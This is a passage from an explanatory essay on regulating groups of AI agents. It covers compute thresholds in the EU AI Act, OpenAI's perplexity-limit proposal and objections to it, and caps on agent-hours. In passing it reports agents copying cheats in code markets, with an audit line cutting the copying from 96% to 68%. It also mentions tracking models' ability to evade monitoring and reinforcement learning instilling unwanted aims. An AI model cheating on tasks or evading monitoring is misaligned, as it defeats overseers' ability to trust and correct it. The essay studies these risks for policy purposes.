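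These problems are serious, and many of the proposed measures still need development. But the general approach lets people regulate transactions without understanding how the agents work, the same advantage Drexler saw in readable messages. Some parts of it are also useful without a market. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it has passed hidden tests, and giving honest agents a way to reverse a bad acceptance. In one experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

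### Why rules for one model can miss a group

Many existing and proposed rules apply to models rather than groups. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing those risks and reporting serious incidents. A common estimate of the number of operations, for a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens, is:

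6 × *N* × *D*

Training a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold. Training ten specialists of this size would take three times the threshold in total, but none of them would cross it. The number of copies a company runs doesn't affect whether a model crosses the threshold, because copying a model requires no further training. The software around a model doesn't affect this either, even though it had a large effect on GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

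The Act also lets the European Commission designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Commission may consider how autonomously the model works and which tools it can use. Other parts of the Act cover particular uses, such as selecting job applicants, whatever the size of the model. These provisions could apply to some dangerous arrangements, but a regulator would first have to notice the arrangement. If the agents came from several companies, the regulator might not know whose product to examine.

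### The perplexity proposal

OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence has a similar gap. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) made the case for the proposal's main measure on 22 November, eight days before Altman and Brockman's statement. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI's abilities come mostly from training models to predict text. If so, a measure of prediction could reveal general progress even when nobody knows which new abilities to test for.

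To calculate perplexity, researchers take human-written text and record the probability *p* that the model gave to each token before processing it. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. If the model gave every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects transformative new abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor AI well enough.

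Davidmanheim objects that companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000. If one company divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,400, their average losses per token are 1.0 and about 0.71, so the second model looks much closer to the limit. The companies could avoid this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

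Deliberate manipulation would be harder to prevent. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. If such a model gave words containing Z almost no probability, its perplexity on ordinary text would be very high. They still think the limit would do some good, but less than other ways of slowing AI development.

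Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomes the data and offers to work on shared measures, but objects that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks such as programming and receives rewards for good results. As an example from the figures, Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss before this stage but ability scores of 127 and 149.

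The limit could stop the weaker of two models. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技, reports Kaplan's comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss but scored only 137. A limit between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Kaplan also expects that companies would respond with more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models unwanted aims.

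His objection also applies to groups, although his examples are single models. If companies could not train a better predictor, they would have more reason to run larger groups of the models they already had, and a perplexity limit would not restrict the size of those groups.

Kaplan also suggests tracking models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. The last is the most useful for groups because it measures what the whole group achieves. Tests of overall ability would cover groups only if the testers tested models in groups. According to Anderson, the safety reports developers publish with new models contain very few tests of several agents together.

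Limits on models would still restrain groups to some extent, because a group's behaviour depends heavily on the model it runs on. Mythos 5, for example, had a much higher rate of truces, and Opus 5.5 refused to copy cheats. Holding back the next model would therefore also delay the groups that companies could build from it, but it would not limit what companies could do with the current model.

A separate rule could apply to the total amount of work that agents do together. OpenAI's proof about fluid motion took up to 880,000 agent-hours. A regulator could, for example, require a review before any job of more than 100,000 agent-hours. But agents on faster computers do more in an hour, so the limit would need regular revision. A company could also split an 880,000-hour job into nine smaller ones, each below the limit, and run them under different names. The regulator could detect this only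 if it knew who owned the agents and which of them were working together.
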